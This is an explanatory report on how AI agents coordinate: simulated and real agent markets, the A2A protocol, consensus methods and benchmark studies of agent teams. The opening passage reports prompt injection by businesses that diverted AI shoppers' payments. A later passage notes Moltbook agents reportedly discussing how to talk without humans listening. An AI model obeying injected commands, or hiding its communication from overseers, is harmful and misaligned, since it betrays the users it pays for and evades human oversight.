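The models differed most in how well they resisted manipulation. Some businesses advertised fake awards, invented reviews or false warnings about rivals' hygiene, and others used prompt injection, which disguises commands to the model as ordinary text. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the strongest injection had some success against Gemini. With GPT-4o and two of the small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the business that used it.

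Results from simulations like this one need careful interpretation. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) re-examined an apparently strong result about protective rules in a simulated agent market and found that it depended largely on the software around the models.

### Do newer models trade better?

Experiments with newer models have produced mixed results. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a double auction, the format most stock exchanges use. Buyers and sellers both post prices, and a trade happens when a buyer offers at least what a seller is asking. The 11 buyers and 11 sellers each had a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25. In the ideal outcome, six units sell at $2 and the traders gain a total of $7.50.

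Human traders got close to that price in the economist Vernon Smith's 1962 experiments. GPT-5.4 agents achieved only 36% to 67% of the possible gains, depending on the round, or about $2.70 out of $7.50 in their worst round. Gemini achieved 58% to 83% and GPT-5.4 mini 79% to 91%. The GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers by one cent and mostly refused to trade until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed, and by then the round was often over. A longer round might have produced more trades, but slowness is itself a drawback. The experiment can't establish that small models are generally better traders, since it wasn't designed to test that.

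Buyers' agents can also be easy to steer. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels. Five weak models picked the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time, while more capable ones weighed price and quality. Even those differed in what they chose from the same rooms, with GPT-5.4's choices averaging $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini's $393. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small versions of GPT-5.4 strongly favoured the first of two identical tools, and adding praise to a tool's description raised its share by about 43 percentage points. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found a strong bias towards early options in AI shoppers. But these tests varied the order of a list, not when offers arrived, so they don't show whether Microsoft's first-proposal effect has weakened.

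Customers may still do well when trade concentrates on one seller. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied markets in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Trade between AI agents was far more concentrated on one seller than trade between people, but prices were usually lower and consumers nearly always gained more.

In the most realistic experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees. The agents interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated without asking for approval, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel markets where no goods changed hands, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents did and bought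 it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. People rated both models' deals as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice the disadvantage. The participants were colleagues in a friendly market, and a stronger agent might gain more where the sellers are companies.

### Sandbox economies and equal budgets

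In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade. They classify these economies by their origin and their permeability. A sandbox economy is emergent if it grows out of many separate decisions to use agents, and intentional if somebody designs it. It is permeable if it and the human economy easily affect each other, and impermeable if they don't.

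Microsoft's simulation was intentional and sealed, since the food its agents ordered was not real. Project Deal was intentional and open, since its trades involved real goods. One employee received a snowboard identical to one he already owned. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes Walmart's use of agents to negotiate with thousands of suppliers, which looks like part of an emergent, open economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect that kind to develop by default.

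One worry is that a failure among fast-moving agents could spread to everyone else, as automated trading is thought to have done in the 2010 flash crash. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, could slow the spread. Sealing off the agent economy completely would make it useless, because agents couldn't buy anything for anyone. No single company or regulator can easily choose how open it is, because that depends on what many separate actors do.

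Tomašev and colleagues also suggest designing agent markets for fairness, using an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user gets the same amount of agent currency, and their agents bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue. Suppose two users have 100 credits each. One spends 80 to finish a job tonight, and the other spends 30 on a dataset and keeps 70 for later. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if neither user would prefer the other's purchases and remaining credits to their own. Agents can also trade concessions. If two agents are trying to book the same hotel room, one can give it up in exchange for credits and spend them on something its user cares about more.

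Equal budgets don't guarantee equal results, because a more capable agent may bid better with the same money. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and Project Deal provides some evidence for it. Everyone started with $100, but people with Opus agents still got better prices. People without agents would need some other way to have their preferences counted. Somebody would also have to issue the currency, choose what to auction and decide when to renew the budgets.

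### Who runs the market

Most agent markets have a center of this kind, even though no planner assigns the work. In Magentic Marketplace, agents register with a central server that runs the search, carries the messages and handles the payments. The exchange in Struski and colleagues' experiment records outstanding offers in an order book, rejects offers that don't improve on the best one so far, chooses at random who acts next and ends each round. In IEMAS, an auctioneer uses the platform's predictions about the agents to help decide who gets each task and what everyone pays.

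Whoever controls the order of listings or the timing of messages can decide which seller gets the business. A booking site could use listing order to determine 88% to 100% of the choices made by Kireyev's five weakest models. If agents accept the first proposal they receive, a marketplace could favour a seller by delivering that seller's messages slightly earlier. It could also remove the advantage of arriving first by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together.

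The center may remain important even as agents improve. Fradkin and Krishnan expect mature markets to combine each agent's price with a quality score based on its record, much as advertising auctions account for relevance. The scores would protect buyers from cheap but unreliable agents, but would also give whoever calculates them a large say in which agents get work. The auctioneer would then be doing part of an orchestrator's job, and would usually see the losing bids as well.

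The contract net comes closest to a market without a permanent center, because each node runs the bidding for its own tasks. But Smith assumed that every node could reach every other and that they all shared a language. When agents belong to different owners, somebody has to provide the network, settle on the language and give agents a way to check who is bidding.

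## How peer protocols let agents coordinate directly

Peer protocols supply the shared language that Smith assumed. The best known is Agent2Agent, or A2A, which Google announced in April 2025. It lets an agent built by one company hand work to an agent built by another without custom code for each pairing. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists 1.0.1 as the stable version in November 2026, with a release candidate of 1.1 already out.

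### One exchange from start to finish

Suppose a traveler's agent needs a hotel room in Lisbon for two nights. Under A2A, a hotel's agent publishes a description of itself called an agent card, normally as a file at a fixed path on the hotel's website. If the traveler's agent knows the hotel's web address, it can fetch the card. Otherwise it needs a directory or a list that somebody has given it.

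The card lists the agent's name, owner, network addresses, login methods and skills. Each skill has a description and usually some example requests, but A2A has no common vocabulary for skills. One hotel may offer to "book a room" and another to "manage stays", so a language model usually has to judge whether a skill fits the job. In *A2A v1.0*, a two-part guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) compares the example requests to product copy because other agents read them when deciding where to send work.

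The traveler's agent should then check that the card is genuine, because a thief could copy the hotel's card and change only the address that receives the requests. To prevent this, the hotel can sign its card. Software first arranges the contents in a standard order and format so that both sides work from identical text, and the hotel signs that text with a private key. The traveler's agent checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character has changed. But a thief can sign a false card with their own key, and that signature will pass. Ghumare therefore treats whether to trust the organization behind the key with the work as a separate decision.

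Next, the traveler's agent logs in by one of the methods on the card and sends a message. The hotel's agent can answer a simple question about parking directly. For a booking, it creates a task with its own identifier. The task moves through defined states such as "submitted" and "working", and ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. If the hotel's agent needs to know whether the guest wants breakfast, the task pauses at "input required". The traveler's agent can ask to cancel at any point before the task ends, but the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed.

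The traveler's agent can follow progress by asking repeatedly, by keeping a connection open, or by giving the hotel's agent an address to notify. Notifications suit jobs that take hours, since neither side has to keep a connection open. The same notification may arrive twice, so an agent that orders a taxi when the booking completes must avoid ordering two.

The hotel's agent may pause the task again at "authorization required" before it charges anyone. If the traveler's agent is working for another agent, it can pass the request up the chain to somebody with the authority to approve it. Ghumare recommends sending card details or passwords over a separate channel, because every agent in the chain can read the messages. Approval at one pause doesn't carry over to later requests.

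When the booking is done, the hotel's agent returns a confirmation. A2A doesn't move money, so payment needs a separate protocol. Google Cloud and PayPal are working on one that handles payment authorization alongside A2A.

### Agents, tools and who governs the standards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, connects an agent to tools and data. The hotel's agent might use MCP to look up free rooms in the hotel's database and A2A to send the traveler's agent an offer. The traveler's agent sees the offer but not the database, because A2A is designed to work with each side's tools, memory, model and plans hidden from the other.

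In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), Rachel Neriya Schifter, whose company Eon uses both MCP and A2A, distinguishes them by who interprets the data. An MCP server returns rows of data for the caller to interpret. An agent reached through A2A chooses which tables to combine and may even define the metric. This is convenient, but the caller has to trust judgments it didn't see.

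A2A and MCP now belong to the same foundation. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Linux Foundation's newer Agentic AI Foundation, which MCP had joined as a founding project in December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation has grown from fewer than 40 member organizations to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. AGNTCY, a Cisco-backed framework for finding, identifying and connecting agents, moved to the Linux Foundation in July 2025, according to The Letter Two's *Linux Foundation Takes Charge of AGNTCY* (2025).

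An open-source community maintains the Agent Network Protocol, which aims to be more decentralized. Each agent's owner controls an identifier that leads to a document containing the agent's public keys. Two agents with no prior contact can check each other's keys without joining the same platform, then negotiate a message format. However, the protocol's own type of identifier keeps that document on the owner's web domain, so it still relies on the domain-name system.

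### Deciding together without a planner

A2A covers interactions between a client and the agent it gives a task to. It doesn't specify how 1,000 agents should agree on one plan, but distributed computing has older methods for that.

The simplest peer protocol is a shared list of tasks. An agent claims a task by writing its name beside it, and the software accepts the claim only if no other agent has already claimed the task. The claim should expire unless the agent keeps renewing it, so that a crashed agent doesn't hold a task forever. With one request and one reply per claim, 1,000 agents can each take a task using 2,000 messages. The list prevents duplicate work but doesn't make agents choose well. In Cursor's flat design, agents avoided the hard tasks even after the locking problem was gone.

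Voting suits questions that need one answer, such as which of three file formats to use. If every agent sends its vote to every other agent, n agents send n(n − 1) messages, or 999,000 for 1,000 agents. If language models had to read every vote at 100 tokens each, one decision would take about 100 million tokens. Ordinary software can count the votes with far less computation if they are in a fixed format rather than written as paragraphs of argument. A single vote counter would need only about 2,000 messages to collect the votes and announce the result, but every agent would have to trust it.

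Voting also improves accuracy only if the agents make different mistakes. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than a single agent.

Gossip is a way to spread news without a central sender. Alan Demers and colleagues at Xerox described it in 1987 as a way to keep copies of a database consistent. In each round, every agent that has heard the news passes it to another agent chosen at random. The number of informed agents nearly doubles each round at first, so the news reaches most of a group of 1,000 in about ten rounds. Reaching the last few agents takes several more rounds, because by then most messages go to agents that already know. Gossip needs about n log n messages for n agents, or roughly 7,000 for 1,000 agents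 using the natural logarithm.

A sender with a complete address list could reach everyone with 999 messages, fewer than gossip needs for one announcement. But with gossip, no agent has to know or contact everyone, and the news still spreads if some agents fail. Gossip can also carry votes. If each message bundles all the votes its sender has heard, every agent can learn every vote with tens of thousands of messages instead of the 999,000 that direct messaging would take, though each message may contain up to 1,000 votes. Agents should forward the original text, since a language model that rewrites a message at every step could gradually change its meaning.

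### When some agents are faulty or dishonest

Gossip protocols spread false information as efficiently as true information, and a dishonest voter can send different votes to different agents. Consensus algorithms ensure that the honest agents reach the same decision even then. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f members that may do anything, including lie.

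Three agents can't reliably agree if one of them may lie. Suppose A, B and C must agree on whether to accept a supplier's offer, and A announces its choice first. A tells B to accept, but C tells B that A said to reject. Either A gave two different answers or C is lying, and B receives the same messages in both cases. B has to follow A in case A is honest, so it accepts. But if A is the liar, C follows the same reasoning and rejects, so the two honest agents make opposite decisions. With a fourth agent, D, the three that heard from A can tell each other what A said and follow the majority, and a single liar can no longer make the honest agents disagree.

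The same arithmetic works for larger groups. With 1,000 agents, up to 333 may be faulty. The group can't wait for more than 667 votes, because the other 333 may never arrive. Any two sets of 667 agents share at least 334 members, so at least one of the shared members is honest. An honest agent won't vote for two conflicting decisions, so two conflicting decisions can't both get 667 votes.

Digital signatures help because they prevent C from forging a message from A. If every message is certain to arrive within a known time, signatures also remove the need for 3f + 1 members. The internet doesn't guarantee arrival times, so a silent agent may be slow rather than faulty, and the group still needs 3f + 1 members even with signatures.

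This protection requires many messages. Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, a widely used algorithm from 1999, has two rounds in which nearly every member messages every other member, so a group of 1,000 would need about two million messages per decision. A committee of 100 would need about 20,000 but would tolerate only 33 faulty members, and somebody would have to choose the committee.

Consensus doesn't make a decision correct. If all 1,000 agents misread the supplier's terms, they will agree on the wrong answer. The guarantee assumes that nobody can add members at will. Copying an agent is easy, and anyone who controls 334 of the 1,000 can break the guarantee.

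### What agents do on these protocols today

Eon's assistant, Buzz, answers employees' questions from a company's cloud inventory, customer records, support desk and call transcripts. A central router picks a specialist agent, passes it the question and assembles the reply. About twenty specialists run inside the same program, where A2A would add nothing. Eon uses A2A in three cases where agents had to run elsewhere. One agent holds credentials that Buzz shouldn't have, another changes on its own schedule, and customers can connect their own agents, whose code Eon will never see.

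Schifter found the agent card most useful. A customer's administrator pastes in an address and credentials, Buzz reads the card, and the router can send the next question to the new agent. But she also found that A2A has no proper place to record who is asking. Eon needs to know because "active customer" can mean different things in different teams and regions, and because an answer must include only what the person is allowed to see. Eon put the user's identity into a field meant for grouping conversations, which works because Eon controls both ends of the connection. It also had to write an extension so that a second person could check where an answer came from. Schifter would choose A2A again, though her account appears on the blog of the foundation that hosts the protocol.

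Buzz uses a peer protocol within a central design, and this may be typical. More than 150 organizations back A2A, but *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* (Dougherty, 2026) reported in September that usage remained low and that even the most advanced multi-agent work still ran on a single machine. The directory *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* found agent cards from 421 providers, of which 258 met the specification. Even a valid card may lead to an agent that does little. Most of the company cards examined in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work* (Lane, 2026) listed one generic skill and came from the service that hosted the company's documentation.

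Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. People could connect their agents and watch them post and reply. Within days the site reported about 1.5 million registered agents, and people shared screenshots of agents founding a religion and discussing how to talk without humans listening. Many readers thought they were seeing a large society of agents organize itself.

In early February, researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. The data showed that only about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The site had no way to check that a poster was an AI, so a person could write as an agent. For a time, outsiders could also edit existing posts. The database also exposed agents' access tokens, private messages between agents and about 35,000 email addresses. Moltbook closed the hole within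 hours of hearing about it. Some of the conversations were presumably real, but nobody can tell which from the posts alone. The number of accounts was a poor guide to the number of independent participants, and a vote on Moltbook would have been easy to rig.

### Where centers return

Moltbook's agents ran on many people's computers, but all their posts went through a single site and database. Systems built on peer protocols can also become centralized in less obvious places.

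A2A defines no standard interface for a registry, so Ghumare expects anyone running a large fleet to build or buy a directory of agents. The *ARD Specification*, a separate proposal, would let agents search for tools and other agents and verify who published them. The operator of a directory that thousands of agents use can send business to one hotel and away from another, much like a marketplace that controls the order of its listings. The operator can also learn what people want from their agents' searches. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, includes searches that an agent makes during a task when it finds that it needs help. An agent that searches for a debt adviser and then a divorce lawyer reveals a good deal about its principal to the directory's operator, even if it never contacts either one.

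Verifying identity tends to create another central authority. Two agents can check each other's signatures without help, but they need somebody else to confirm that a stranger's key belongs to a real hotel, for example. Domain registrars and the companies that issue web certificates already do part of this job. Voting would be much safer if agents had to prove that each one represents a different person, but somebody would have to issue that proof and could refuse or withdraw it.

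Most agents also need somebody else's machines to run on. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all built A2A into their cloud services, according to the A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). Encrypting messages between agents doesn't necessarily hide the messages from the host, because an agent has to decrypt a message before using it. A cloud operator with deep enough access to its machines can read an agent's context in plain text, whatever protections the software has (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, *When Agents Handle Secrets*, 2026).

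Agents hosted separately can still share dependencies. Vaughan and Vaughan (2025), in *Distributed Agent Reasoning Across Independent Systems With Strict Data Locality*, built a prototype in which a clinic, an insurer and a specialist network each kept their own records. The clinic's agent sent the insurer's agent a short summary of the case, with a code in place of the patient's name, and the insurer's agent consulted the specialist's. The three systems had no shared database or central planner, but they all ran the same company's software, so a flaw in it could have affected them all. The test used invented patients and checked only that the basic exchange worked.

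The companies that dominate hosting and models also help govern the protocols. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the eight top-tier members when the Agentic AI Foundation started, according to DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*. Shared governance makes it harder for any one of them to change A2A alone, but it doesn't give users many suppliers to choose from.

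The dependence on a few models may be the hardest to see from outside, since A2A hides which model an agent uses. Agents with different owners, hosts and names can all run on the same model. If they do, an outage of that model stops them all, and a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 agents in a consensus group run on one model, and an attacker finds a message that misleads it. The group can tolerate 333 faulty members but now has 600, even though every owner is honest.

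## Measured speed, cost and errors

Researchers can run a planner with workers and a group of peers on the same model to compare the two structures while holding nearly everything else constant. Cursor's trial and error changed too many things at once to allow such a comparison. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, reports a much more controlled test of 260 configurations, each combining one benchmark, one model and one way of organizing agents.

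### The 260-configuration study

The study covers six benchmarks, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five structures, the simplest of which is a single agent. In the "independent" structure, three agents work separately and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them. A centralized team has an orchestrator and three workers, which go through up to five rounds of assignments and reports. A decentralized team has three agents that debate for three rounds to reach a consensus. The hybrid structure is a centralized team whose workers also send each other some direct messages.

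All five structures had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so three agents had to share the computation that one agent could use alone. Teams usually get more computation than the single agents they are compared with, as Kimi's swarm did, and extra computation can raise scores by itself.

The table gives the single agent's average success rate on five of the benchmarks and each team's change relative to it. In finance, for example, +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

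| Task | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line jobs, centralized teams did 19.2% worse than a single agent and independent agents did 1.7% better. Averaged over all the benchmarks and team structures, teams performed almost the same as a single agent (−0.3%).

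The task mattered far more than the choice between an orchestrator and a debate. Centralized and decentralized success rates differ by at most about five percentage points on each of the five tasks in the table. Both kinds of team gain more than 25 points in finance and lose more than 20 in planning.

Records of the runs show why. A typical finance question requires news, company filings and an estimate of how a deal will affect operations. Separate workers can research these at the same time, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent has to search one source after another and often doesn't examine any of them in enough depth.

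The planning tasks come from the game Minecraft. A single agent makes a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and messages about the other two used part of the budget.

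Kim and colleagues report coordination overheads of 58% for independent agents, 263% for decentralized teams, 285% for centralized teams and 515% for hybrids. These figures match the increase in average turns over a single agent. A single agent took 7.2 turns and a centralized team 27.7, so the overhead is (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2, or 285%. The paper also describes the overheads as extra tokens, but that is hard to reconcile with equal token budgets, so it is safer to read them as extra turns. At the study's average of 4,800 tokens per task, a single agent could use about 670 tokens per turn and a centralized team about 170.

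### Two measures of error

The study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralized teams. These figures measure "trace-level" amplification, an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the record of each run. They are not ratios of wrong answers, since single agents already failed 53.4% of the time and independent agents could not have failed 17 times as often.

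The "task-level" measure is closer to what most people would expect:

error amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

Kim and colleagues report figures of only about 1.1 to 1.3 on this measure. Applying the formula to their average success rates gives 1.18 for independent agents, which failed 63% of the time, and almost exactly 1 for both centralized and decentralized teams. For someone who needs correct answers, these are the most important numbers.

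The trace-level figures may still indicate how much effort a structure wastes, but their meaning is unclear for independent agents, because those agents exchange no messages and the study records no coordination failures for them. Trace-level amplification alone also didn't predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other factors.

The kinds of mistake each structure made are better evidence for the value of checking. Single agents left out information they had already found in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. The rate was 8.3% for centralized teams, 11.2% for decentralized teams and 24.1% for independent agents. Contradictions followed the same order. An orchestrator that compares several reports apparently catches somewhat more mistakes than peers do in a debate, and both catch many more than an aggregator that compares nothing. The independent agents were at an unusual disadvantage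 because their aggregator did not take even a simple majority vote, which could have removed some of their mistakes.

Adding channels for checking didn't always help. Failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments affected 12.4% of cases for hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams and 3.2% for decentralized ones.

### How well the results predict anything else

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, it explained about 37% of the variation in results (R squared = 0.373). A much simpler formula, using only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reached 0.360, so measuring overhead, message density and error amplification added very little.

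The full formula did better at ranking structures, and picked the best one for 87% of the configurations left out. It did badly on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which Kim and colleagues tested only on web research. For each one, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be best. With GPT-5.2, centralized and decentralized teams both scored 48%, against 45% for a single agent. Gemini 3.0 Pro did best in a decentralized team (50%, against 44% centralized), and Gemini 3.0 Flash in a centralized one (48%, against 40% decentralized).

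Kim and colleagues say their best-supported finding is that teams add little once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, but the statistical evidence is weaker than this suggests. The term for this effect in their formula is no longer significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks. The term that remains significant shows only that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as single agents. The office tasks are also an exception to the finding, since decentralized teams improved on a single-agent score of 62.9%.

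All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. If stronger models can do more alone, teams may now gain less on these particular benchmarks, though people will also give them harder jobs. The results about which tasks can be divided well among agents should stay valid longer than the percentages, because even a better model has to do the steps of a sequential task in order.

### Assigned and self-claimed tasks

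Kim and colleagues measured accuracy under a fixed budget, which doesn't show how long a team takes. Mieczkowski and colleagues timed teams of one to five agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team wrote a math library, analyzed simulated data or drew an image in code, and each job had twenty parts. In one experiment the researchers assigned the parts in advance, and in the other the agents claimed parts themselves while exchanging messages.

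The median speedup over a single agent was 1.36 when tasks were assigned and 0.88 when agents claimed their own. A job that takes one agent an hour would therefore take about 44 minutes with assigned tasks and 68 minutes with self-claimed ones, so the typical self-organizing team was slower than a single agent.

Agents that claimed their own work interfered with each other. Two would edit the same file at once, and one would silently overwrite the other's changes. Some replaced files that a teammate had finished in an earlier round, or started on a function before anyone had written the code it depended on. The median number of failed tests was 19 for self-organizing teams and 4 for teams with assigned tasks. Self-organizing teams also had more rounds in which an agent used tokens and sent messages but completed nothing. Some of the messages only encouraged other agents.

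Adding agents to these teams generally increased token use more than speed. A team that finishes twice as fast as one agent but uses three times as many tokens has a token multiple that exceeds its speedup by 1. The median excess was 0.02 when tasks were assigned and 1.17 when agents claimed their own. As self-organizing teams grew, they used more tokens without gaining any further speedup.

Decentralized teams coped better with slow members. In each round, the slowest agent finished a median of 2.64 seconds after the average when tasks were assigned, compared with 1.42 seconds when agents could claim any remaining task. This advantage might matter more in longer jobs, where one agent can be stuck for an hour.

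The experiment probably overstates the advantage of central control. The researchers divided the work knowing exactly which parts depended on which, so no orchestrator had to work out the dependencies, spend tokens on a plan or correct a bad plan. The self-organizing teams also lacked clear rules for claiming work. A task list that accepts only one claim per task would prevent some of their conflicts, and separate copies of the code would prevent others. The results are therefore good evidence that conflicts are expensive, but weaker evidence that only a planner can prevent them.

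A central program can also prevent conflicts without planning anything. In *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated robot arms that each choose their own next action. Each arm sends a short structured report of its choice and any limits that choice places on shared objects. A program with fixed rules then finds the largest set of compatible actions and stops the other arms. On a sorting task in a confined space, this method succeeded about as often as having the arms converse, and it used less than a seventieth of the communication.

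### When the center is wrong

Central planning did worse in another set of robot experiments. In *DynaHMRC*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of fixed arms, wheeled robots, wheeled robots with arms, and drones. The teams packed objects, sorted colored solids or made sandwiches, and often had to search several rooms for what they needed.

DynaHMRC was compared with COHERENT, an earlier centralized system in which one language model reads every robot's observations and the whole history, then issues a command to every robot at each step. In DynaHMRC, each robot has its own language-model agent, which chooses the robot's next action based on what it can see, what it remembers and what others have told it. The robots elect a leader after each one describes its abilities, proposes a division of labor and makes a short campaign speech. The others use the leader's plan as a guide but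 still choose their own actions, and the leader updates the plan after periodic group discussions.

With two kinds of robot, COHERENT completed 64.8% of tasks and DynaHMRC, using GPT-4o, completed 79.6%. With four kinds, COHERENT completed 55.6% and DynaHMRC 86.4%. DynaHMRC reached 96.3% with four kinds when it used a smaller model that Yu and colleagues had trained for these tasks, but that result reflects the training as well as the coordination structure. The GPT-4o version also did better than COHERENT in seven of eight tests in which a robot joined or left partway through. The exception was a test in which a drone dropped out of a team of four.

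In one run, COHERENT's central model misjudged how much of the task was done, so every robot stood idle while an object was still missing, and the team was slow to look for it. A robot planning for itself could have made the same mistake, but the others would not automatically have shared it. Yu and colleagues also argue that a central summary tends to lose or delay details a robot needs, such as a failed grasp or a blocked route.

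Decentralization may have used more computation. Each call to DynaHMRC's smaller model used about 1,100 tokens on average, and each call to COHERENT's planner about 2,230. But COHERENT makes one call for the whole team, while DynaHMRC makes one for each robot. On those averages, a step with four robots would take about 4,400 tokens under DynaHMRC, before counting any group discussions. DynaHMRC usually needed fewer steps when using the smaller model, which would offset some of the difference.

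The elected leader also mattered, since the trained model's success rate on tasks with fixed goals fell from 85.3% to 72.2% without one. Removing the feedback that tells robots whether an action worked lowered the rate even more, to 52.2%. DynaHMRC's success therefore supports combining local decisions with some central guidance and frequent checking. It doesn't show that robots do best without central guidance.

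### Settings between the two extremes

*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) varied the amount of central control more systematically. It used the same model and the same five agents throughout, with a setting that runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a centralized system receives the whole request, plans the work, picks workers and reviews their results. At 1, a decentralized system receives the whole request, and whichever agent holds it can answer it, split it or forward it. Between 0 and 1, a coordinator divides the request into pieces and sends each piece at random to one of the two systems, with odds that depend on the setting. The pieces are small at settings up to 0.5 and larger above that.

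Peng and colleagues tried fifteen settings on five collections of reasoning questions. They used one collection, MMLU-Pro, twice, with agents that had learned from different practice questions each time.

| Questions | Centralized (0) | Decentralized (1) | Best setting in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7% | 95.3% | 88.7% |
| AIME | 61.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, practice on BBH | 66.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% |
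| MMLU-Pro, practice on MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% |
| RBench-T | 55.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% |
| SMFR | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% |

No single setting was best in all six cases. An intermediate setting won in five of them, but there were thirteen intermediate settings and only two extremes, so an intermediate one was more likely to win by luck. Luck could easily explain a lead of 1.5 points, as on MMLU-Pro with practice on BBH, but it is a poor explanation for the result on RBench-T, where all thirteen intermediate settings beat both extremes.

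The gains may have little to do with mixing the two systems. Peng and colleagues point out that one of the winning settings sent every piece to the decentralized system, and another sent nearly every piece to the centralized one. The second setting, 0.0001, differs from full centralization mainly because the coordinator divides the request first. Compared with full centralization, it raised accuracy from 21.7% to 75.0% on BBH and from 24.3% to 41.1% on SMFR, though accuracy on AIME fell slightly, from 61.9% to 60.0%. The system also executed the pieces and combined the answers differently, so dividing the request may not explain all of the improvement.

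It is probably the main source of the gains, however, which would fit the finance results in Kim and colleagues' study. A request can also be divided well regardless of who works on the pieces. In every setting between the extremes, one coordinator divided the request, tracked which pieces depended on others and assembled the answer, even when the decentralized system did all the work in between. Smaller pieces also gave more consistent results from run to run.

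### From small teams to large fleets

None of these experiments used more than nine agents, and most used three to five. At that size the two structures are hard to tell apart. For example, an orchestrator with three workers has three links, and so does a group of three peers. Peers have far more possible links than an orchestrator and its workers only in much larger groups.

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns a team of n agents takes on one task:

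turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with the 7.2 measured for a single agent, and about 400,000 for 1,000 agents, which would make large fleets impractical. But the curve comes from very small teams, and it would apply to a large fleet only if the fleet kept the same pattern of messages as it grew. Cursor's layers of planners avoid that pattern by keeping the number of reports each planner reads roughly constant.

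Tests with somewhat larger groups suggest that the problem is real when nothing limits the messages or helps agents combine what they know. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that token costs grow with the square of the number of agents, while performance rises and then falls, most sharply in logical reasoning. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 to 20 agents usually increased the number of tasks it completed, but efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), groups of two performed 15% to 49% worse than a single agent working on the same problems, and groups of 50 performed 80% to 100% worse on the harder tasks. The agents gathered the information they needed but failed to put it together.

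*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that structured coordination keeps overhead under control as teams grow. The most detailed evidence comes from *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes ScaleMAS, a system with no planner and no direct messages between agents. Agents publish finished pieces of work to a shared store, cite the earlier pieces they relied on, and search the store when they need something. A search returns a fixed number of results, however many agents are writing, and ranks them by relevance and how often other agents have cited them.

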